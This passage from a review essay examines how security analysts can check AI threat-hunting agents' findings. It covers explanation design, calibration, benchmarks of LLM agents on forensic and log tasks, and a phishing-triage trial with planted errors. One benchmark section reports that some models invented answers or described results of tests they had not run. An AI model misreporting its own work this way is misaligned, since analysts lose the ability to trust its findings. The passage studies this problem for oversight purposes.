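*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a similar approach for AI tools. Most tools recommend an answer and then explain why it is right. Miller thinks this leads people to rely on the tool too little, because they distrust it, or too much, because they fix on its answer. He also points out that the explanation is about the tool, while the decision maker mainly wants to understand the world. In the backup case, the analyst needs to know what happened on the file server more than why the agent called it theft.

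Under his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which hypotheses to examine and the tool provides evidence for and against each. His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry and itchiness as evidence against. In the backup case, an analyst could add "restore test" as a third explanation and have the agent search for evidence about it.

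Miller recommends this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. He expects that it will take more effort than accepting a recommendation and that people will like it less. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. His paper sets out the framework but doesn't test it. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later found that, compared with giving recommendations, a version of the framework improved people's accuracy and reduced their reliance on the AI, but slightly increased under-reliance.

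A hunting agent can't completely avoid making recommendations, because choosing which cases to show is a kind of recommendation. An analyst who opens the backup case knows that the agent flagged it as suspicious. Miller's design therefore works better for investigating a finding than for choosing which findings to raise.

An agent may not need to hide its conclusion, as long as it also gives the analyst the means to challenge it. Miller cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

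### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The paper illustrates this with a maze. If an AI says a maze has a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Knowing which parts of the maze most influenced the AI would help much less.

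Fok and Weld collected published results on 29 tasks and checked whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. In five tasks the explanation allowed verification, and the pair did better in all five. In 21 tasks it didn't, and the pair did better in none of them. One of those 21 was a fraud detection task that resembles security work. In the other three the pair did better, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were published, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

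Suppose the hunting agent explains its verdict by writing, correctly, that the account logged in from a new machine and created an archive, as data thieves often do. This doesn't help the analyst decide between theft and migration. A genuine change ticket from the previous week that named the machine would nearly settle the question. Fok and Weld note that verification can work in one direction only. If a route drawn through a maze hits a wall, that doesn't prove the maze has no way through. Similarly, a missing ticket doesn't prove theft.

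Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A route to one exit is little help, because the person can't tell whether another exit is nearer. They predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would let people check the answer. They haven't tested this, but it is a good argument for showing rival explanations in a finding, since the analyst also has to choose the best of several.

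The maze also helps explain why an empty search result is so hard to check. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions may take a very long time to find but are quick to check. Nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that such a problem has no solution. Similarly, a hunt that finds nothing gives the analyst nothing to check the way they could check a route drawn through a maze.

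Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. Similarly, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, use "verification" to mean that qualified experts test an AI's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, without needing an account of its inner workings. An analyst can check the login this way by opening the record, whatever the agent's reasoning was. But to check a statement that the agent searched the network logs, the analyst needs an automatic log of the agent's queries, because the statement is about the agent's own conduct.

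### When a check is worth its cost

Even a possible check may take too long to be worthwhile. It pays when

v < p × d × L

where v is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the finding is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, and L is the loss that the analyst avoids by catching it.

Suppose the agent decides that the backup case is a migration and proposes to close it. The 23% estimate for theft is then also the chance that the agent is wrong. Discovering a theft now would save, say, 200 hours of work later. Phoning the backup team takes 15 minutes and would expose a theft only 80% of the time, because whoever answers may not know about every move. The call would save an expected 0.23 × 0.8 × 200, or about 37 hours, so the analyst should make it. Rereading the agent's explanation takes only two minutes, but its chance of exposing a theft, d, is close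 to zero, because the explanation will look as good as it did before if the agent has misjudged genuine records.

Most findings carry much less risk. If the chance of theft were one in 1,000, the same call would be worth just under 10 minutes, so a 15-minute call would take more time than it was worth. If the interface put the server list, the tickets and the old backup server's job history on one page, and the analyst could learn as much from that page in five minutes, the check would be worthwhile again. Interface design can therefore determine whether a routine finding is worth checking.

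A tool's design can separately affect how long a finding takes to check and how likely the analyst is to catch an error. Checking is faster when each claim links to its record and the analyst can run the query without rewriting it. Naming the rival explanation makes errors easier to catch, because the analyst then knows which records would distinguish between the two explanations. A list of unsearched sources makes the analyst more likely to notice that the search was too narrow. A polished summary may be quick to check but make errors harder to catch if it leaves out records that don't fit the conclusion. Including every possible detail slows the check, because the analyst has to find the useful part.

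The inequality leaves out the harm that a check can do. Fok and Weld describe cases in which the AI's answer is right but its explanation is faulty, so the person wrongly rejects the answer. If e is the chance that a check leads the analyst to reject a correct finding, and M is the resulting loss, the check pays when

v < p × d × L − (1 − p) × e × M

Analysts have to estimate these values. After months of correct findings, an analyst may reasonably think p is tiny and stop checking, which looks the same as automation bias from the outside. Analysts spend their own time on the check, while the company bears most of the loss from a missed theft. Telling analysts to be careful doesn't make a check quicker or more revealing.

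### What a checkable finding contains

These arguments suggest that a finding should include eight items. The list is a reasonable design based on the theory, but no experiment has tested all eight together.

| Item | In the backup case | What the analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An intruder may be using the backup account to collect files. The machine is unlisted, no ticket covers a move, and the archive is in a temporary folder. | See exactly what the evidence has to support |
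| Rival explanation | The backup team moved the nightly job to a new machine | Look for facts that separate the two |
| Raw records | Links to the login at 02:10 and the file creation at 02:25 | Confirm that the events happened |
| Exact query | `account = "svc-backup" AND event IN ("login", "file_create")` | Run it again, or change it |
| Time range | The 90 days up to 06:00 on Tuesday | Judge whether "never used before" is justified |
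| Sources not searched | Outbound network traffic; the backup team's messages | Decide where to look next |
| Refuting evidence | The old backup server ran no job that night | Weigh it against the claim |
| What would change the verdict | Confirmation from the backup team, or an upload of the archive to an outside address | Choose the most useful next check |

A finding should link to the original records, because analysts can't search a screenshot. It should also give the time range, so they can see that "never used before" means "not in the last 90 days". If the backup team uses the machine for an annual test, a longer search would reveal this. Heuer's question about what should be visible if a hypothesis were true helps analysts choose which unsearched sources to check. A thief would probably try to send the archive somewhere, so outbound traffic is an obvious place to look.

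Refuting evidence can make a large difference. Suppose the old server goes quiet in half of all migrations but on only 10% of the nights when a thief uses the account. The likelihood ratio is then 1/5, and if this fact is independent of the others, the chance of theft falls from 23% to about 6%. If the alert contained only supporting evidence, the analyst's estimate would be nearly four times too high.

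The agent's list of rival explanations might also omit the right one. Analysts can partly guard against this by writing down an explanation or two of their own before reading the list, though this takes extra time.

### What a confidence score can add

Many tools attach a confidence score to each finding. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the findings are correct, so that about 80% of findings scored at 80% are true. To test this, analysts can group past findings by score and check what share of each group was correct. This requires many confirmed outcomes, especially for low scores. If the scores are calibrated, analysts should expect only about three real intrusions among 300 findings scored at 1%.

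Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 8% of an agent's findings are true and it gives every finding a score of 8%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help the analyst tell the true findings from the false ones.

Calibration can also fail when a tool moves to a new setting. If a developer calibrates a detector on test data in which half the cases are malicious, a score of 90% means the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 1% of cases are malicious, the prior odds are 1:99, so the same evidence gives odds of 9:99, or a probability of about 8%.

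A well-calibrated score does help with deciding what to investigate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, connect the score to the costs of the two possible errors. If investigating a harmless alert costs C<sub>FP</sub> and closing a malicious one costs C<sub>FN</sub>, escalating is the cheaper choice when the probability of an attack exceeds

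C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

They assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9.1%, for investigating an alert. They argue that a score without such a threshold can mislead, because an analyst may close an alert scored at 40% as probably harmless.

To test their proposal, the researchers trained two detectors and ran them on a public set of network traffic. They compared a baseline that escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 50%, a "misaligned" display that they assumed would make analysts wait for 70%, and their own design, which used calibrated scores and the 9.1% threshold. With their design, one detector's missed attacks fell from 27,400 at baseline to 77, while its false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The other's missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286, and its false alarms rose from 12,959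 to 20,396. When each missed attack is counted as ten false alarms, the weighted total of errors fell by 93% for the first detector and 83% for the second.

No analysts took part. Each "interface" was a rule that applied a threshold to the scores, so the test can't show how people would respond to the display. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a study with 40 participants but had not yet run it. They also changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Their plot of cost against threshold suggests that the threshold accounted for much of the effect, because costs rose steeply with it even when all the scores were calibrated. The design also includes a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold. The rule never had any effect because it counts only scores between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain,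 and these are always above the 9.1% threshold.

The threshold also simplifies the choice to escalating or closing a case, as Chowdhury and Tanvir acknowledge. At a 6% chance of theft, the backup case falls below the 9.1% threshold and would be closed. But a 15-minute phone call would still be worth about nine hours on the earlier figures, because it takes much less time than a full investigation.

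An analyst who sees only a score also can't spot mistakes in the reasoning behind it. If the agent includes the quiet old server but counts the unlisted machine and the missing ticket separately, it arrives at about 11% instead of 6%, which moves the case across the threshold. But if the finding lists both the unlisted machine and the missing ticket, someone who knows how the backup team works can see that late paperwork would explain them both.

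## Tests of hunting agents working alone

A finding that includes its queries, records and rival explanations helps only if analysts can use them to spot the mistakes that agents make. Researchers have looked for these mistakes with benchmarks, sets of test cases with known answers. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much help the agent gets. The agent may have to answer questions that point towards the attack, judge a small set of records already selected for it, or search a large database with no hints.

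### Answering questions about a known attack

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on 229 questions about 25 incidents, which the researchers built from free training exercises for junior analysts. Each incident comes with evidence, such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory. The agent runs forensic tools and answers the questions in order, and a separate model compares its answers with the correct ones. The researchers reworded the exercises to make it harder for a model to recall a published solution.

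The test covered 11 models. The best was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in 2025, which correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each incident but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5, also from 2025, averaged 80.7% and fully solved 5. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 57.9% and fully solved 3.

If errors were independent, an agent that answered 82% of questions correctly would complete about 4 in 25 nine-question incidents. Claude completed 8, which suggests that its errors came in clusters. One reason is that later questions often depended on earlier answers. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic couldn't answer any questions about it. An analyst who finds a wrong step should therefore recheck everything that relies on it.

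Newer models have scored higher on a different set of guided questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used Boss of the SOC, a public competition from Splunk. Agents search Splunk logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. In results published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4%, and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

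These agents had help that a hunting agent would not get. For 23 of the questions, they received the official answers to earlier ones. They lost points for a wrong answer but also got a hint, so they knew they had made a mistake and could try again.

The competition data dates from 2017, and its answers are public. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the logs and tools, Opus 4.8 still scored 50.0% from the questions alone, and 74.8% when it also had the earlier answers. Fable 5 scored only 14.6% and 19.9% under the same conditions, so its 88.4% is better evidence that it can investigate logs. The ranking is also unstable. In a later set of runs, Terra and Sol fell to 77.9% and 78.8%. OpenAI had changed the account's verification status in between, but the researchers do not claim this caused the drop.

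How much an agent searched was a poor guide to how well it searched. Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls over the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit raised its score by less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues explain that the extra money often paid for more queries after the agent had already missed the important field. A long list of queries is therefore not enough reason for an analyst to trust a finding.

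### Judging records that someone else selected

Jajodia and colleagues also tested triage on 135 network alerts, 55 real and 80 false. The agent had to decide whether each alert was real, using a short recording of the traffic. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised 54 of the 55 real alerts and wrongly accepted 7 of the 80 false ones. GPT-5 recognised 52 and wrongly accepted none.

These are good results, but real attacks made up a far larger share of the alerts in the test than they would in a SOC. If one alert in 1,000 were real, Claude's error rates would give a precision of about 1%. GPT-5's precision is harder to estimate because the test included only 80 false alerts. GPT-5 got all 80 right, but a model that wrongly accepted 3.7% of false alerts would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, and its precision would be about 2.5% if one alert in 1,000 were real.

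False alarms were a larger problem in *AuditBench*, a benchmark of detailed computer logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) presents the benchmark, which contains 51 short recordings of malicious and harmless activity on Windows and Linux machines. The researchers staged 25 and took the other 26 from a public dataset made for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The logs list the programs that ran, the files they opened and the connections they made.

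The five models, all from 2025, had four tasks: deciding whether activity was an attack, and finding signs that an attacker had set up lasting access, moved to another machine or copied data out. They received the logs in pieces, usually of 400 lines, and could not query for more. A program compared the times, files and machines in their answers with the correct ones.

On the DARPA recordings, every model recognised all five attacks in the first task. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of the 145 harmless pieces, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Gemini's perfect recall was easy to achieve because a model got credit for an attack if it flagged any piece of the attack's recording. The shortest attack recording had three pieces, so a model that flagged 80% of pieces at random would have caught that attack 99% of the time.

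Detecting movement between machines was the hardest task. The DARPA recordings contained 19 cases, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash found 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 6 and GPT-5 found 1. An analyst who checked Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39 findings would see that 33 were wrong. Anand and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 0.05% for the model because they divided those 33 by all 61,121 log lines.

The models missed most of these movements even though the text they received contained every relevant record, so failed searches were not the cause. An agent can therefore overlook the important record even when it has the complete set.

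### Searching without hints

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests agents on a task much closer to an open-ended hunt. A simulator combines recordings of 106 attack procedures into campaigns, changing the times and the names of users and machines. Each test gives the agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The agent writes its own queries and has to submit the exact time of each malicious event.

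Results from April 2026 cover five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. No run found every event. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every tactic (an attacker's aim at a given stage, such as stealing passwords). Opus 4.6 reached that level for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other models reached it for none.

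Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, announced that the same model found an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, a much higher figure. Both figures can be right if a few tactics account for most of the events. Suppose nine tactics have 10 events each and a tenth has 1,000. An agent that finds half the events in each of the first nine tactics and none in the tenth averages 45% per tactic but finds 4% of all the events.

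The right measure depends on what the analyst needs. One correctly flagged event may be enough to reveal that an attacker is present. But to remove the attacker, the analyst needs to know every machine and account involved, and an agent that misses a whole tactic could leave some of them out.

Parts of the design could have lowered the scores. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, each hunt was limited to 50 queries, so some agents may have run out before they finished. The correct answers come from Sigma rules, a public format for describing suspicious log events. An agent gets no credit for a malicious event that the rules don't cover, although finding those events is the main purpose of a hunt. Simbian's chief executive is one of the three authors, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models need help.

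MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that Opus 4.6 still did best in Simbian's wider test of 11 models, which included Opus 4.7. The results do not include Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. These three models' high scores on Splunk's questions suggest that they might improve on 3.8%, but a question about ransomware reveals that there is ransomware to find.

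### Which errors a reader can see

The benchmarks count every wrong answer as one error, whatever the cause. The cause matters to a reviewer because it affects whether the error can be detected from the finding alone.

| Error | What the analyst sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | An error message, an unfinished step or no answer | Reading the report |
| Fabricated record | A specific record that looks genuine | Trying to open the record |
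| Real record misread | A genuine record with a wrong description | Comparing the record with the claim |
| Benign explanation overlooked | Genuine records, accurately described, with a wrong verdict | Knowing what else could produce them |
| Malicious event never retrieved | Nothing | Searching in a different way |

Failed tool calls were common among older models. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of Jajodia and colleagues' questions, often after several incorrect commands. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, ran out of turns on 62.9%, mostly because it kept repeating the same command. Analysts can easily spot an unanswered question, but a faulty command doesn't always produce an error. If an agent misspells a username in a filter, the query may run normally and return no events, which looks the same as finding nothing suspicious.

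Jajodia and colleagues found that some models invented answers or described the results of tests they had not run. Such fabrication was one of the three main causes of failure for o3-mini and the two smaller Llama models, but not for GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Software can catch many invented records by checking that each exists, as Microsoft's agent does before it raises an alert.

That check doesn't catch a misread record. In one of Jajodia and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had to identify which machine was scanning another for open ports. It looked at the total traffic between them and named the wrong machine. The traffic was real, so an analyst who only confirmed that the two machines had communicated would have accepted the answer. An analyst can catch this mistake by checking which machine tried to connect to many different ports. When the researchers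 changed the question so that the model first had to say whether there was any evidence of a scan, it counted connections by port and got the right answer.

The false alarms in *AuditBench* show that a model can describe a record accurately and still reach the wrong verdict. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false positives that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence" of an attack. The task existed and had that name, but administrators also clear logs. Microsoft's agent, which had a precision of about 80%, made similar mistakes.

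Telling the models about innocent explanations seemed to help. Anand and colleagues rewrote the models' instructions to describe each kind of attack more precisely and to rule out some common false alarms, such as temporary system files. On the data theft task, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 0.12 to 0.62. Some of this gain may not carry over to new cases, because the researchers studied false alarms from the same benchmark when revising the instructions.

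Using a second model could also expose some false alarms, since only one or two of the five models made most of them. But requiring two models to agree would also discard real attacks that only one noticed. If GPT-5 had to confirm each of the 19 movements between machines in the DARPA recordings, at most one would remain.

Events that the agent never retrieves are the hardest to notice. In another of Jajodia and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since withdrawn, searched a copy of a computer's memory for web addresses that an attacker had visited. Its query kept only addresses containing certain file types, such as .exe and .zip. The correct address ended in .php, so the query excluded it, and the agent reported no sign that the attacker had visited any address. An analyst could have spotted the missing file type by reading the query, but would have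 had no reason to doubt the conclusion after reading it alone.

Anand and colleagues analysed false alarms instead of misses, partly because a miss usually leaves no output to study, which also makes misses hard for reviewers to examine.

### Why software flaws are easier to confirm

AI agents also search for security flaws in software, and a reviewer can often test an agent's claim by carrying out the attack. Suppose an agent reports that customers of an online shop can read each other's orders. The reviewer logs in as one test customer and requests an order that belongs to another. If the shop returns the other customer's private details, the flaw is real, regardless of how the agent found it.

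*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for models working without such a test. Six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, read pieces of source code and judged whether each contained a flaw. They wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the safe pieces.

The researchers also built a system that tests running web applications and separates suggesting a flaw from confirming it. A language model studies the application and proposes requests that might expose a flaw. Ordinary software then sends the requests and applies fixed rules to the responses, for example by comparing what an attacker receives with what a legitimate user receives. The researchers call this deterministic confirmation because the same responses always lead to the same verdict.

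Dahiya and colleagues say that this step cannot produce false positives "by construction", yet they report a false positive rate of under 20% for the system. Fixed rules prevent the model from inventing a successful test, but the rules can be wrong. In the shop example, a rule that checked only for another customer's name would wrongly report a flaw if the shop published customer reviews under real names. The "under 20%" figure also comes from a different task than the 15% to 46%, and the researchers were testing their own system, so the numbers don't show how much confirmation reduced false alarms. Confirmation should still help because, as in the shop example, the test gives a reviewer evidence that does not depend on the model's judgement.

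Analysts can seldom test an intrusion hypothesis this way. A software flaw usually remains until someone fixes it, so a reviewer can try the attack again, preferably on a copy of the application, but an intrusion is a past event. For the backup account that logged in at 02:10, the analyst can rerun the agent's query, but this only confirms the login. Staging either a theft or a migration on a test network would produce a similar login and archive, so neither experiment would show which one happened that night.

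The verdict also depends on who was using the account and whether they had permission, and the telemetry may not record either. The analyst can sometimes find out in other ways, such as by calling the backup team.

Analysts can test some parts of an intrusion directly. For example, an analyst can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer to see whether it encrypts files. This could establish that the program is ransomware, but the analyst would still need the logs to find out who installed it and which other machines the intruder reached. If the program encrypts nothing, the analyst learns less, because malware can stay inactive when it detects a test environment. Flaw hunters have a similar problem, since a failed attack doesn't prove that an application is safe.

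### What the scores leave out

A model can score higher and still give reviewers more wrong answers to catch. On Jajodia and colleagues' questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 31.0% and GPT-4o on 45.4%. But GPT-4o gave up on many of the questions it couldn't answer, while Claude usually answered anyway, so Claude gave wrong answers to 23.6% of all the questions, compared with 19.2% for GPT-4o.

The next generation of models gave fewer wrong answers but rarely gave up. GPT-5 gave up on only 0.44% of questions and answered 14.94% wrongly, so about three quarters of its failures were wrong answers, compared with about two fifths for GPT-4o. If reviewers caught most of the wrong answers, GPT-5 would clearly be the better assistant. If they caught almost none, GPT-5 would still fail less often overall, but a larger share of its failures would go unnoticed.

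None of these benchmarks measured how many wrong answers a reviewer would catch, how long the checks would take, or how often the reviewer would reject a correct answer. Anand and colleagues did assess the models' explanations. On a scale of 1 to 5, explanations of real attacks averaged between 3.79 and 4.64, depending on the task. But another language model gave the scores, and it rated only explanations of correct findings. An analyst needs to tell good findings from bad ones, so a useful test would also check whether explanations of false alarms are less convincing.

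Reviewers may also know things that the agent doesn't. Anand and colleagues considered four of the 19 shared false alarms difficult to label without outside information. One involved a change to an email program's spam settings. Someone at the organisation might recognise the change at once, or might accept the model's explanation without thinking about who could have made the change.

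## Experiments with security analysts

To measure how many of an agent's mistakes analysts catch, researchers have to include known errors in the findings they show analysts and record how the analysts respond. Few have done this with security professionals. The most informative trial used phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or deliver malware.

### A trial with planted errors

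Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and SOC analysts then determine which are dangerous. Microsoft sells an agent that gives each reported email a verdict and a short explanation. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company, each of whom triaged 25 real emails.

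The analysts were randomly divided into three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group first saw the emails that the agent had flagged, along with its verdicts and explanations. The 59 in the "Blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

For each email, the analysts had a folder with a screenshot, the text, a list of links, images of the linked pages, and safe copies of any attachments. They had to label each email malicious or not malicious and couldn't go back. Their pay ranged from $35 for an honest effort to $85 for the top 10%, depending on speed and accuracy. They earned four accuracy points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

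The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the collection, so Bono had to create some. To make a false negative, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to not malicious, and attached the explanation for a similar harmless email. For example, he paired an email that imitated Microsoft 365 with the explanation for a genuine one. He made sure no detail in the borrowed explanation obviously conflicted with the email.

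Each analyst's queue contained one planted false negative and one planted false positive, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly. The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct.

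### How analysts responded to wrong verdicts

The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email. The control group saw no verdicts, so its error rates show how hard the emails were to judge without help.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers, Aware group | Wrong answers, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Benign (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
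| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |

The Aware group missed 46% of the planted false negatives, compared with 17% for the control group. Each analyst saw only one, so about 26 of 56 people missed theirs in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the control group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 12 to 46 percentage points. The control group found these emails no harder than the other malicious ones, so the emails themselves don't explain the gap. The security analysts made the same omission error as Skitka's students, even though they had all the evidence in a folder.

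The benign verdicts also helped a lot. Analysts who saw them correctly passed 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 65% for the control group. Over a whole queue, they judged about four more harmless emails correctly and missed 0.3 more malicious ones. Under Bono's scoring, they gained about four points and lost about 1.2.

The results for wrong malicious verdicts are less clear. Analysts accepted 54% of the planted false positives, while the control group, judging for itself, called 48% of the same emails malicious. Bono found no statistically significant difference, and the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. He concludes that analysts weren't "rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts. But with groups this small, the analysts' true rate could be anywhere from about 13 points below the control group's to 25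 points above it, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial commission error.

The verdicts may not explain the whole difference in missed emails. The Aware group read the flagged emails first, so its analysts reached the planted false negatives during a long run of almost entirely harmless emails. The Blind group read its emails in the same order without verdicts, so comparing these two groups would separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the order. Bono uses the Blind group to analyse productivity, but compares errors only between the Aware and control groups.

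It is also hard to say how much of this was automation bias, because following the agent was often sensible. Suppose an analyst thinks an email looks malicious, but the agent calls it benign. The agent's benign verdicts are wrong one time in 20, so the odds that the email is malicious start at 1:19. In the control group, analysts called 83% of the planted false negatives malicious, but also 35% of the harmless emails, so the analyst's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. That raises the chance that the email is malicious to only about 11%. With four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless one, calling it malicious gives a higher expected score only if that chance is above 20%.

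An average analyst in this trial could therefore have earned more by trusting the agent over a vague suspicion. Stronger evidence, such as a link to a fake login page, should have changed the analyst's mind, but the results don't show how many of the missed emails contained it. The best choice also depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, as Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed, the threshold for flagging an email is a 9.1% chance of an attack, and the analyst should flag the same email.

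The planted errors differ from an agent's real errors in two ways. Bono removed obvious conflicts between the explanation and the email, which may make the planted errors harder to catch, since a real agent might describe a link or sender in a way that exposes its mistake. He also planted errors on emails that the agent had originally recognised as malicious. An email that really deceives the agent may also be better at deceiving people, which would make the planted errors easier to catch than real ones.

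### The case for closing benign verdicts automatically

Microsoft's product already automatically closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts review only the flagged ones. Bono thinks this is the right design. He argues that analysts usually agree with harmless verdicts, so reviewing them takes time and adds little protection.

The trial's headline result assumes that emails the agent doesn't flag are closed automatically. Bono estimates that analysts with the agent would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, if the agent makes no mistakes and about 12% of the emails are malicious. With 20% malicious and an agent with 80% precision and recall, the estimate falls to 3.1 times. No analyst worked this way during the trial, so Bono calculated the figures by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.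 In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

He also says that auto-closing does not reduce protection, but the evidence for this is weak. One of his research questions was whether recall would stay close to recall with manual work, and he suggested a margin of three percentage points either way. Recall was 70% with the 80% agent, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the gap to four points, which was not statistically significant. However, four points is still outside the suggested margin, and a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference that large.

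Auto-closing the emails that an agent calls benign can miss malicious ones. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. The agent flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious. The other 24 malicious emails are among the 880 that it calls benign, so auto-closing misses all of them.

If analysts review those 880 emails with the agent's verdict on the screen, they catch 54% of the 24, or about 13, and wrongly flag 14% of the 856 harmless emails, or about 120. Without seeing the verdict, they catch about 20 but wrongly flag about 300.

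The time this takes is less certain because Bono's table of times uses inconsistent units. It lists the Aware group's time per email as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 seconds for harmless ones and 50.5 seconds overall, which is impossible. If the overall figures of 50.5 seconds for the Aware group and 56.9 seconds for the control group are correct, reviewing 880 emails takes about 12 to 14 hours.

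However, the figures are much more consistent if they are in minutes and the overall figure is the time for the whole queue. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each take 50 minutes. The control group's figures also add up this way. If so, reviewing the 880 emails takes about 27 hours with the verdicts and 35 without. The next table uses minutes and applies the trial's error rates to all 1,000 emails.

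| Way of working | Malicious emails caught, of 120 | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, analysts read everything | 99 | 311 | 39 |
| Auto-closing, analysts read flagged emails | 84 | 13 | 5 |
| Analysts read everything and see every verdict | 97 | 133 | 32 |
| Analysts read everything but see only malicious verdicts | 104 | 313 | 40 |

In the last row, analysts would have to read the unflagged emails mixed with others so that they couldn't tell the agent had cleared them.

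Auto-closing saves a lot of time but catches the fewest malicious emails, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email does. Suppose each false alarm takes another 15 minutes to resolve. Reviewing the emails judged benign with the verdicts visible then takes about 57 hours, including the false alarms, and catches 13 more malicious emails, or one for every 4.4 hours. Hiding the verdicts catches another seven, each taking about 7.6 additional hours.

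A company should auto-close emails the agent judges benign if it expects to lose less than 4.4 hours from an average missed email. If it expects to lose more, it has a reason to have analysts review those verdicts, even though they will accept many of the wrong ones. By Bono's own figures, this review would catch about half of the agent's misses, though he calls the protection minimal.

The real benefit may be smaller than these figures, because analysts may pay less attention than they did in the trial. Each analyst in the trial read only 25 emails, and one in 20 benign verdicts was wrong. In the example, there are 880 emails to read, and one in 37 benign verdicts is wrong. A team could also review a random sample of the closed emails, which would take less work but catch fewer of the misses.

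### Explanation styles and wording

The phishing trial presented the verdict and its explanation together, so it can't show whether a different explanation would have helped. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways to explain an AI's recommendation about a security alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

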